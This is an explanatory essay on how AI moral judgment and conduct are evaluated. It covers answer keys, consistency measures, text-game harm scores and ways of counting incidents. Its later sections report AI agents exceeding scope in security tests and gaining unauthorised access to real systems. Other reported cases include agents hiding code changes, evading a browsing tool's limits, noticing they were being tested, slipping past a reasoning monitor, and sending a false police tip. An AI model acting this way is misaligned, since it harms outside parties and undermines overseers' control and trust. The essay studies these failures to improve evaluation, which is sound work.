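Written scenarios are still useful. They let researchers repeat a test exactly, include emergencies that would be dangerous to stage, and change one fact while holding everything else fixed. Real logs are messy, often private and never quite the same twice. If one system handles a busy Monday badly and another handles a quiet Tuesday well, the difference may come from the days rather than the systems.

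The strongest argument for scenarios is that they allow such matched pairs. In the care-home case, researchers could replace the daughter with an inquisitive neighbour and change nothing else. If the software then mentions the fall less often, the cause must be either the caller's relationship to the resident or randomness in the software's answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests 22 models in this way, varying the consequences that a scenario emphasises, its emotional force and the closeness of the people involved. It finds that nearly all the models respond to such changes.

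A good set of pairs includes changes that should alter the verdict and changes that should not. Suppose three systems each face 100 pairs of both kinds:

| System | Verdict changes after a relevant edit | Verdict changes after an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 85 | 5 |
| Rigid | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 85 | 80 |

The rigid system would rank first on a test with only irrelevant edits, even though it ignores relevant ones too. If the test had only relevant edits, it could not tell the discerning system apart from the erratic one.

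Architecture researchers could use the same method to find where a program goes wrong. They would prepare each case in three forms: the relevant facts as symbols, the whole log as symbols with its hundreds of irrelevant entries, and the raw log. If a program scores 95%, 60% and 55% on them, its accuracy drops most when it has to select the relevant facts, so its designers should look at attention and memory. A program that scores 95%, 92% and 55% selects well but often fails to turn raw sensor readings and notes into symbols.

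## What answers are scored against

The same verdict can be marked right or wrong depending on the answer key. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers. In 52 of them (75%), researchers compared a language model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers or experts. In 28 (41%), they checked whether the model judged consistently when they repeated a question or asked about similar cases. In only ten (15%) did they ask whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning it fell within acceptable limits even if it differed from a particular answer.

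### Five keys for one case

In the care-home dilemma, a mother falls and doesn't want her daughter to know, and then the daughter phones. Suppose 60% of people would keep the fall private and 40% would tell the daughter.

| Answer key | What counts as correct | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | Keep the fall private | The most common answer is the one to match |
| Spread of human answers | Keep it private 60% of the time, tell 40% of the time | The system should reproduce disagreement as well as agreement |
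| Experts | Whatever a panel of nurses or ethicists recommends | Training improves moral answers, and experts mostly agree |
| Ethical theory | Whatever the theory implies, such as the option that does most for everyone's well-being | The theory is right, or following it is the only aim |
| Range of reasonable answers | Either, as long as the software does not lie | People can tell an unreasonable answer from one they merely disagree with |

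A study that models human moral judgment needs to score its model against people's answers. The majority answer is enough for a rough test of a program like MoralDM, which gives one answer to each dilemma. Random noise can change an ACT-R model's answer from run to run, so the full distribution of people's answers is a better standard for it. Experts' answers are useful only for modelling experts, and answers derived from a moral theory are useful only for testing whether people follow that theory.

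In an agent-building study, finding that 60% of people would keep quiet is evidence about what people accept, but it does not make keeping quiet right. A moral theory works as an answer key for checking that a program applies that theory correctly. It cannot be used to choose which theory to build in, since each of the two Cogent drone agents would pass under its own theory and fail under the other's. Experts' answers suit work with professional standards, such as nursing, and a range of answers suits an agent that serves people with different moral views.

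### Accuracy and spread

Two measures make the difference between the first two keys exact. For case *i*, let pᵢ(a) be the share of people who give answer *a*, qᵢ(a) the probability that the system gives it, and mᵢ the majority's answer. Over *n* cases,

expected accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(mᵢ)

The total variation distance for a single case is

TVᵢ = ½ Σₐ |pᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a)|

The total variation distance between the system's answers and people's answers is 0 if both give each answer equally often, and 1 if they have no answer in common. With only two possible answers, it equals the absolute difference between the share of people who choose one of them and the share of the system's runs that choose the same one. Researchers average the distance over the cases.

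If people split 60 to 40 on every case, a system that always gives the majority answer has a distance of ½(|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.40. The table compares this system with two others.

| System | Expected accuracy | Distance | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 100% | 0.40 | 100% |
| Answers in the human proportions | 60% | 0 | 52% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.10 | 50% |

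The majority system would be a poor model of a population because it always gives the same answer to a given case. The proportional system models the population perfectly but would be a strange source of advice, since two nurses who asked it the same question would get opposite answers 48% of the time. The coin comes close to the human spread without using any information about the case, so a small distance from that spread on evenly divided cases is weak evidence of anything.

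The choice between the two keys matters less as people agree more. When people split 95 to 5, the majority system's distance falls to 0.05 and the proportional system's accuracy rises to 95%.

Researchers have to calculate the distance case by case. If people split 60 to 40 on each of 100 cases, a system that always gives the majority answer in 60 cases and always gives the minority answer in the other 40 matches that split overall, but its average distance is 0.48. Researchers also need enough people per case. If the true split is 60 to 40 and only ten people answer, the observed share will miss the true one by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect system would appear to be off by about that much.

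### Language models and divided opinion

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used this distance on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with 51,776 judgments by its members. They asked a model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of human and model answers that found the person's conduct acceptable. The GPT models had an average gap of about 0.25. A panel that drew answers from all ten models did slightly better, at 0.22. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gaps grew to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel.

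Tossing a coin would also have given an average gap of about 0.25, because the dilemmas were spread almost evenly over levels of agreement from 50% to 100%. On the most divided dilemmas, it would have given a much smaller gap than any of the models.

Russo and colleagues then prompted the models with sets of moral values sampled from people's explanations of their judgments on similar topics. The average gap fell to 0.08, far below the gap for a coin flip. On dilemmas with little agreement, it fell to 0.05, about what a coin flip would give when the majority is between 50% and 60%. The values came from the same data set as the answer key, so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing.

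Newer models also give much more uniform answers than people do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 2,262 requests for everyday social advice, such as whether to confront somebody or stay composed. Ten people chose between two courses of action in each scenario, and each model answered 20 times. Where people split evenly, the models on average repeated their preferred advice more than 91% of the time. Average agreement among ten models from different families never fell below 83%, so a user who switched assistants would usually get the same advice.

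Taubenfeld and colleagues use the comparison with human answers as a diagnostic, because a model that advises millions of people can push them all the same way on questions that divide the public. They do not conclude that an assistant should pick its advice at random in proportion to how often people give each answer.

A human-modelling study can also score how answers change with the situation. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, 132 people judged versions of 20 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. Their willingness to break the rule rose by 12 percentage points when doing so would help someone close to them, and by 8 when the text spelled out the good consequences. For most models, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect. One small model agreed with people on 35% of the original dilemmas and GPT-4o-mini on 65%, but the small model's shifts correlated more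 closely with people's for two of the three kinds of change. Twenty dilemmas are few for such correlations, but scoring against only the original verdicts would miss this difference.

Verdicts can also match when the reasons behind them differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on 500 items from ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sets of cases for utilitarianism, deontology, justice, virtue and common sense. It scored the models against the majority answer of three people, which it treated as a practical point of comparison and not as moral truth. The models matched that answer on 88% to 89% of items.

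For actions they judged wrong, the people and the models also picked the principles at stake from a list of ten. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and justice, the overlap is 1/3. In the common-sense cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two leading models. A model's reasons match a person's only slightly less than another person's do, and the leading models' reasons match each other much more closely.

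An agent can differ from people without being defective. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts models' moral explanations by stage of moral development and finds that 86% fall in the two highest stages, roughly the reverse of the human pattern. This is a clear failure if the aim is to model human reasoning, but a designer might welcome more principled explanations. The paper also finds that some models argued at a high stage but chose actions that fit a lower one, which a designer would welcome less.

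### A majority that contradicts itself

An answer key built by majority vote can be inconsistent even if every voter is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with three judges applying a law that makes a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
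| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If a benchmark used the bottom row as its answer key, a program that applied the law could match at most two of the three answers, because matching all three would require inconsistent answers.

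Moral questions can produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone agrees that telling the daughter is wrong if and only if the resident's request still stands and her injury is minor. If 60% of people accept each premise, and their views on the two are unrelated, only 36% accept both (0.6 × 0.6). Each premise then has majority support, but 64% of people deny that telling the daughter is wrong. If 80% accept each premise, 64% accept both, so most people also accept the conclusion and the contradiction disappears.

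List and Pettit prove that other voting methods have the same problem. They look for a method whose results are always complete, consistent and closed under logic, so that the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgments. No method can guarantee this and also meet three conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- It gives everyone's judgments equal weight.
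- It treats all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on the individual answers to that question.

A benchmark designer therefore has to give something up. The designer could let people vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, which would make the defendant liable. The designer could instead let one person decide, much as MedEthEx learned from a single ethicist, but this would ignore everyone else. A third option is to require a larger majority. For three questions, List and Pettit's safe threshold is more than two thirds, which with three judges means all of them and would leave the answer key in this example empty.

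Snoswell and colleagues draw on this work when they write that combined judgments have a "high probability" of being inconsistent or unreasonable. The theorem shows only that inconsistency is possible. How often it occurs depends on how people's views are distributed, and a benchmark with one unrelated question per case may never expose it.

### Experts who write the key

Experts can correct some common mistakes, but their wording affects the score too. In their reanalysis of *MoReBench*, Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of criteria in which a philosopher and a language model had made the same or nearly the same moral point. They scored the same answer against both criteria in each pair. The answers met the philosophers' versions 81.4% of the time and the models' versions 89.4%, largely because the philosophers often included an extra requirement in a criterion.

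The philosophers' lists also left things out. Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosopher's. Almost half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or presentation, such as connecting the reasoning to a conclusion, and some of these may not be moral considerations. Even so, an answer that included a sound point missing from the key would get no credit for it.

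A more general key may not distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. After the rewrite that raised scores by an average of 18 points, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89, about one point below Claude Opus 4.6. Either the two models are almost equally good at this task, or the new criteria are too easy to show the difference between them.

### Whose answers?

An answer key also depends on where the people whose answers it uses live. Most of Ritov and Baron's participants left the food convoy on its course, but most of Dehghani's Iranian participants who held human life sacred diverted it. A program that gives one fixed answer can't match the majority in both groups.

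*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* offers an explanation for such differences. American students rated the value of people in various roles, such as a nun, a soldier or a thief. British and Chinese students then decided whether to save a person or group from death by causing the death of another. A random-walk model used the American ratings to predict the British and Chinese students' choices and response times.

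When the groups at stake differed in size, the model accounted for 91% of the variation in the data from 58 British students and 93% in the data from 39 Chinese students. It fit the British data without a bias towards inaction, but the Chinese data required a strong one, with the random walk starting 57% of the way to the boundary for doing nothing. Without that bias, the model accounted for 32% of the variation in the Chinese data. The researchers estimated the size of the bias from the same Chinese answers rather than predicting it.

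If this account is right, many Chinese answers would be marked wrong under an answer key based on British students, even though both groups value the same lives. A human-modelling study can report a separate score for each population. Agent-builders have a harder choice, because they must decide how reluctant to act their agent should be, and they can't settle that with a survey.

Cultural groups differ in how often they approve of sacrificing one person to save others, but they all rank three versions of the trolley problem in the same order, according to earlier research that the manuscript cites. An answer key that scored the order of cases would therefore suit more populations than one that scored each verdict. Few benchmarks could have tested this, because almost all the ethical and psychological frameworks in the papers Snoswell and colleagues surveyed come from Western traditions.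 The exceptions include tests based on ancient Sanskrit tales and on traditional Chinese culture.

### Scoring reasonableness and consistency

Snoswell and colleagues would rather drop the search for a single right answer to most moral questions. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they start from the fact that reasonable people disagree and still have to cooperate. They propose to score four things:

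- **Reasonableness:** the verdict falls within an acceptable range.
- **Justification:** the system gives adequate reasons, and those reasons really are what led to the verdict.
- **Consistency:** it treats morally similar situations alike.
- **Mistakes:** when it goes wrong, it does so in an understandable way.

The care-home software could pass by keeping the resident's fall private and suggesting that her daughter speak to her, or by asking the resident for permission to tell her daughter. It would fail if it made up a report that the resident had slept peacefully. If it mistook a fall for a trip to the bathroom, the staff could learn to expect that error and check for it. The proposal's main attraction is that people can predict what such a system will do and plan around it, even when they disagree with it.

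Researchers have hardly begun to test whether verdicts are reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers that evaluate this, but later describe the same element as "still untouched".

Lazar defines a reasonable response as one that is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, so someone must decide whose society counts and where the limits lie. A designer could accept any answer that at least 10% of people give, in which case both answers to the care-home dilemma would pass, but only the majority's would pass if the threshold were 45%. A prejudice that most people share would pass at either threshold. Requiring good reasons may exclude it, but only if the people judging those reasons do not share the prejudice.

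Generous limits on what counts as a reasonable answer also make a test easy. Suppose that in 90 of 100 two-answer cases both answers are reasonable, and in the other ten only one is. Choosing by coin toss would score 95% on average. Researchers should therefore report results separately for the ten cases with only one reasonable answer, on which a coin toss would average 50%.

Consistency is easier to measure because it needs no agreed answers. The three forms Lazar distinguishes include plain consistency and robustness. Plain consistency means giving the same answer to the same question, which researchers can measure by repeating the question. Robustness means keeping that answer after a morally irrelevant change. A common measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the preferred answer switches. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* collects 60 answers per scenario,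 using three phrasings, two orders of the options and ten repetitions, to keep accidents of wording from affecting its results.

The third form, coherence, means that judgments about different cases make sense together. Lazar and two colleagues tested it with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before, such as more lives saved. A model compared every rung with the same set of unrelated statements. If its preferences are coherent, it should choose higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model without the usual further training scored 10%.

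A system can do well on all of these measures and still be consistently wrong. For example, software that tells relatives everything, regardless of what the resident has asked, is perfectly consistent. Reversing every verdict of a perfectly consistent program on yes-or-no cases would not change its repeat rate or flip rate.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of a human baseline, before anyone decides which values a system should have. This makes sense as an early check, because nobody can rely on an agent whose judgments are inconsistent. But a triage program that always put the richer patient first could be consistent too, and rejecting it requires a view about what is right.

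### Cases with clear answers

The case against answer keys is weaker where hardly anyone disagrees. Almost everyone would agree, for example, that the care-home software should not falsely tell the daughter that her mother has died. Snoswell and colleagues exempt such "extreme cases" from their objection. In these cases all five keys normally contain the same answer, and ordinary accuracy is a sensible measure.

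Language models do better on these cases but not perfectly. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, found that models tended to agree with people when a scenario was clear, and that most were uncertain when it was ambiguous. Taubenfeld and colleagues, in a more recent study of social advice, found that in 15% to 20% of cases even some leading models recommended the opposite of what people clearly favoured. For example, the models encouraged people to express their emotions where human participants preferred composure.

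Agreement in a small sample does not prove that a case is clear. If all ten people who see a scenario give the same answer, support for that answer in the wider population could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Strong agreement within one country does not prove it either, as the Iranian answers to the convoy dilemma show.

A test designer can look for cases on which different populations and rival theories agree. For example, if a drone strike would kill civilians and achieve nothing, a utilitarian has no reason to launch it and a deontologist has a duty not to. Neither Cogent agent should launch the strike, so the designer can mark either one wrong for doing so without deciding which theory is right.

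## Conduct over many steps

A system can give the right answer to a moral question and still fail to act on it. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts and reasons from the ability to act on them. In their view, language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. To measure behaviour, researchers have to give a system a task and record its actions, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

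### Saying and doing

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) turned a trolley-style dilemma into a real choice. Participants could give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice be shocked. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know this. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they chose, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the real decision.

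People's answers can fail to predict their actions even when the totals match. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would shock the single mouse, and 60 actually do: 36 of the 60 who said yes and 24 of the 40 who said no. Then 60% of each group gave the shock, so a person's answer does not help predict what that person does. Researchers compared MoralDM and the CLARION models with people's answers about stories, so the models' success was in matching what people say about dilemmas, which may differ from what they would do.

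Fear, habit or self-interest can keep people from acting on their moral judgements. A machine may fail to act on the judgements it states because different parts of the system, or of its training, govern what it says and what it does. For example, a Soar robot could hold in memory the fact that medicine must never be left unattended, and recite it when asked, even though none of its rules for carrying medicine uses that fact.

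Language models show a similar gap. The Decoder quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on pilot tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, and concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in this setting. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that another model, Claude Fable 5, found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. The model would have answered a benchmark question about price-fixing correctly.

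Tests of judgement are still useful for improving conduct. Snoswell and colleagues argue that it is easier to check a good answer than to produce one, so developers could use a model's moral understanding to train better behaviour.

### Counting harms in text games

Only two of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey used interactive tests. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but later tests face the same scoring problems.

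Jiminy Cricket, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, contains 25 text-based adventure games. The player reads a description, types a command and reads the result. Annotations in the games record whether an action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Snoswell and colleagues consider it the only test in their survey that requires a model to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

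MACHIAVELLI, by Pan and colleagues (2023), uses 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories with more than half a million scenes. It counts an agent's harmful acts over a whole story and reports the total as a percentage of the number that a player choosing at random would commit, which makes different stories comparable. If a random player commits 40 harms in a war story and five in a school story, an agent that commits five in each scores 12.5 in the first and 100 in the second.

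A student experiment with Jiminy Cricket shows how such a score behaves. Şerbănescu (2023), in *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, used an agent in which GPT-2, an early language model, proposes possible commands. The agent learns a value, Q(s, a), for how much action *a* in situation *s* is likely to advance the game. It then adjusts that value before choosing:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w × M(a)

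An action's total score is its game value plus w × M, where M is the action's moral score and w is the weight given to morality. Suppose stealing a key has a game value of 2 and a moral score of −1, while knocking on the door has a game value of 1 and a moral score of 0. With w = 0.5, stealing scores 1.5 and knocking scores 1, so the agent steals the key. With w = 4, stealing scores −2 and knocking still scores 1, so the agent knocks.

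Şerbănescu calculated M from five scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each from −3 to 3. Three versions of the agent played *Suspect*, a game about solving a murder:

| Agent | Overall moral score | Completion after levelling off | Highest completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only morality | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Puts morality first, then progress | 0 | 1.81% | 2.31% |
| Balances both, with w = 4 | −0.82 | 1.34% | 2.95% |

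Şerbănescu concluded that an agent can put morality first without losing much progress. The balanced agent had the highest peak result, but the agent that put morality first did better once their results levelled off.

Neither difference means much. The game has 21 points, so one point is worth 4.8%, and even the best figure is less than one point on average. Şerbănescu acknowledges that there were too few runs to rule out luck. Good conduct also requires unusually little sacrifice in this game, because immoral acts such as destroying evidence usually set the player back.

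When choosing actions, the agents used moral labels that a real agent would not have. Şerbănescu and fellow students had labelled the game's morally significant actions by hand. The moral score came from the game's original labels for the same actions, so an agent that gives overwhelming weight to the handmade labels should avoid immoral acts almost by construction. The experiment therefore tests only how to use moral information that is already available.

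### The agent that does nothing

The agent that considered only morality committed no immoral acts because it got stuck. Early in the game, all its options were morally neutral, so it had no reason to prefer one that would advance the game. Şerbănescu stopped its training after 5,000 steps, a third of the planned length.

The same problem would arise with a care robot. Suppose three robots each have 20 doses of medicine to deliver during a night shift, and observers count harmful acts such as reading private notes or blocking a patient's way:

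| Robot | Doses delivered | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 18 | 2 |
| Ruthless | 20 | 9 |

A ranking by harm alone puts the idle robot first, and a ranking by deliveries alone puts the ruthless one first. A combined score could subtract λ points for each harmful act:

score = doses delivered − λ × harmful acts

The careful robot scores higher than the ruthless one if 18 − 2λ > 20 − 9λ, which is true when λ is above about 0.29. It scores higher than the idle robot if λ is below 9. Anyone who publishes a combined score has therefore made a moral judgement about how many missed doses equal one harmful act, and readers can substitute their own judgement only if they also see both columns.

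Even the idle robot's perfect record is misleading, because 20 patients went without medicine. A test that labels only actions misses this harm. Designers can either label harmful omissions too or make sure that the measure of task success accounts for them.

Agents that get further in a task also have more opportunities to cause harm. If one agent steals once in two chances and another steals four times in 40, the second has stolen more times, but its rate is 10% and the first agent's is 50%. A good report includes the number of opportunities as well as the number of harms.

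Long tasks make small failure rates important. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful act at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of at least one such act in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent's steps are rarely independent. An agent that makes a wrong assumption early may act on it for hours, so most runs could be harmless and a few very harmful. An average over all runs would not show this pattern.

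### From games to computer work

Newer tests give an agent a computer and a realistic task instead of a story. Anthropic has published case studies of simulated work in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. It published them to identify concrete failures that other evaluators can measure.

The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The rate applies to that model and test, not to ordinary use.

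Anthropic had already investigated four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left it open. In a simulation Anthropic later built of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time.

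The researchers also restarted the original runs from chosen points, sometimes after editing the evidence available to the model. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real. When the researchers restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. The original run made the model look more cautious than it was, much as one successful rescue would have misrepresented Winfield's robot.

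Editing the evidence an agent sees helps show what its action depended on. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 changed its behaviour little as researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, until the evidence became unambiguous. Two models with the same record of harm may therefore need different remedies.

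A simulation can predict real conduct only if the agent treats it as real. The newer Claude models took harmful actions in the simulated incident only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% figure implies. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an earlier case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often remarked that three extreme scenarios were tests, so Anthropic left out the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations. Bostyn and colleagues avoided this problem by making participants believe that the shock was real.

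### Language models inside larger systems

Developers often connect a language model to a memory, a planner or a program that checks its actions. The resulting system resembles a cognitive architecture and may behave differently from the model alone.

The Jiminy Cricket agent is a simple example. GPT-2 suggests commands, a learned value function estimates their usefulness, and a moral score can override that estimate. Şerbănescu compared three ways of combining these parts, but none of the three agents was GPT-2 on its own. The experiment can therefore show the effect of changing the moral weight, but not how much the combined system improves on GPT-2.

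Anthropic came closer to that comparison when it tested whether safeguards would have caught its three main security incidents. The models had run without the safeguards used in released products. The cybersecurity classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and those used in an autonomous programming product would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

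A moral checker added to an architecture can repeat the language model's mistake if it relies on the model's own description of the situation. A checker that reads the network address or the robot's sensors has some independent evidence. For example, if the language model misidentifies the washroom as a study room, that alone should not switch off DIARC's norm against taking photographs.

Replaying an old run also doesn't show what the agent would do after the checker blocks it. The agent might stop, ask for help or look for another way to reach its goal. To find out, researchers have to run the complete system and count the harms it causes and the tasks it completes.

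A fair experiment would compare four versions of the same language model: alone, with a memory, with a norm checker, and with both. Suppose they commit 12, 11, 5 and 1 harmful acts per 100 tasks, respectively. The checker prevents seven harms without the memory and ten with it, perhaps because it can then look up what a patient requested last week. Testing only the bare model and the full system would show the fall from 12 to 1 but not how the parts produced it. All four versions should also have similar computing time, since a model that reconsiders each action might improve without any new component. Researchers would need to run each version many times because the language model's answers can vary between runs.

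### Conduct outside the test

Records of systems in use can reveal problems that test designers did not think to include. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and evaded the limits of a browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal impact.

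A list of prohibitions is a poor standard for scoring open-ended work, as one case shows. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a false message saying it might have information about one of them. The site marked the message as spam and did not forward it to the police.

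According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. A checker that looked only for breaches of these bans might have approved the message. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model failed to notice what the form was for, which is a failure of moral sensitivity.

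It is tempting to turn such reports into a failure rate, but the number of cases that come to light depends on at least four things:

expected reported cases = N × o × p × d

The expected number of reported incidents is *N* × *o* × *p* × *d*, where *N* is the number of runs, *o* is the share of runs that offer an opportunity for the harmful act, *p* is the chance that the agent takes such an opportunity, and *d* is the chance that somebody finds and reports the act. The agent's conduct affects *p*, but a count of incidents estimates only the product of all four.

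Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for security incidents and found four serious ones, which involved seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. That rate can be misleading because the search covered many kinds of transcript, and in most of them the model may have had no access to a real outside system, so *o* could be tiny. In the UK institute's test, which deliberately allowed internet access, the rate was nine in 43.

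Developers can also miss incidents. Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Bot Mutiny reports that no one discovered the false police tip until 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore report more incidents even as its models behave better. For example, if agents cause 100 incidents and the company finds 20, and a year later they cause 40 and it finds 36, the published count rises although the number of incidents has fallen by more than half.

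Two independent searches of the same records can give a rough idea of how much is missing. If one finds 30 incidents, the other finds 20, and 15 appear in both, the estimated total is

30 × 20 / 15 = 40

Together the two searches found 35 cases, so an estimated five remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same subtle cases, which is likely when both use the same language model as a reviewer.

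To estimate *p*, researchers need a defined set of opportunities and a record of what happened in each. They could sample 500 occasions when an agent reached a form on a public website and have people check each one, though the result would describe only that kind of occasion. Anthropic says that building evaluations that give a representative picture of behaviour in use is an open research problem. Incident reports are more useful for suggesting new tests than for estimating *p*, and Anthropic has added tests based on its own incidents.

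### Comparing people and machines

A human rate would make a machine's rate easier to interpret if the two could be compared fairly. Reinecke, Mao and colleagues (2023) ask in *The Puzzle of Evaluating Moral Cognition in Artificial Agents* whether a like-for-like comparison is possible. Human moral judgement often depends on intangible properties such as intention, which may have no natural counterpart in an artificial agent.

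Most observers would judge a person who attacked a real company less harshly if that person sincerely believed the attack was part of an exercise. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models involved in its security incidents appeared to believe their targets were simulated, based on the models' written reasoning. In September it withdrew that inference, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

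One answer is to measure behaviour without relying on anyone's account of their motives. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) propose increasing what an agent must give up to act morally and seeing whether it still does so. In the workshop version, they write that they were inspired by developmental and comparative psychology, which study young children and other animals.

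A standard curve can express the idea. Let *c* be the cost of helping:

probability of helping = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bc))

The value of *a* sets how often the agent helps when the cost is zero, and *b* is its sensitivity to cost. If two agents both have *a* = 3, but one has *b* = 0.2 and the other has *b* = 0.6, each helps 95% of the time when the cost is zero, so a test with no cost would not distinguish them. At a cost of 10, the first helps 73% of the time and the second 5%.

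Mao and colleagues applied their method to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Agents whose rewards included others' interests kept helping when it required a greater sacrifice than agents with more selfish rewards would make. This suggests the measure can detect a difference in what the researchers trained the agents to value.

Persistence alone does not prove a moral motive. A script that always opens the door for others has a *b* of zero because it ignores what it gives up by doing so. Researchers could therefore also increase what the agent has to give up to maintain a morally neutral habit, such as tidying a shelf. If the agent stops tidying as soon as it has to give up a lot but continues to help, it responds to such losses and treats helping differently. If it continues both, it may just be rigid.

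Another obstacle is that a person's sacrifice and an agent's have no common unit. Ten seconds of hard physical effort is unpleasant for a person, but losing ten points may do nothing to an agent except change its choices. Researchers could set a separate scale for each by finding the amount of effort or point loss at which the person or agent turns down a reward for itself half the time. They would call that amount one unit, then measure how many units each will accept to help another. Lockwood and colleagues' experiment, in which participants squeezed with varying force to earn rewards for another person, already provides much of the human half of such a test.
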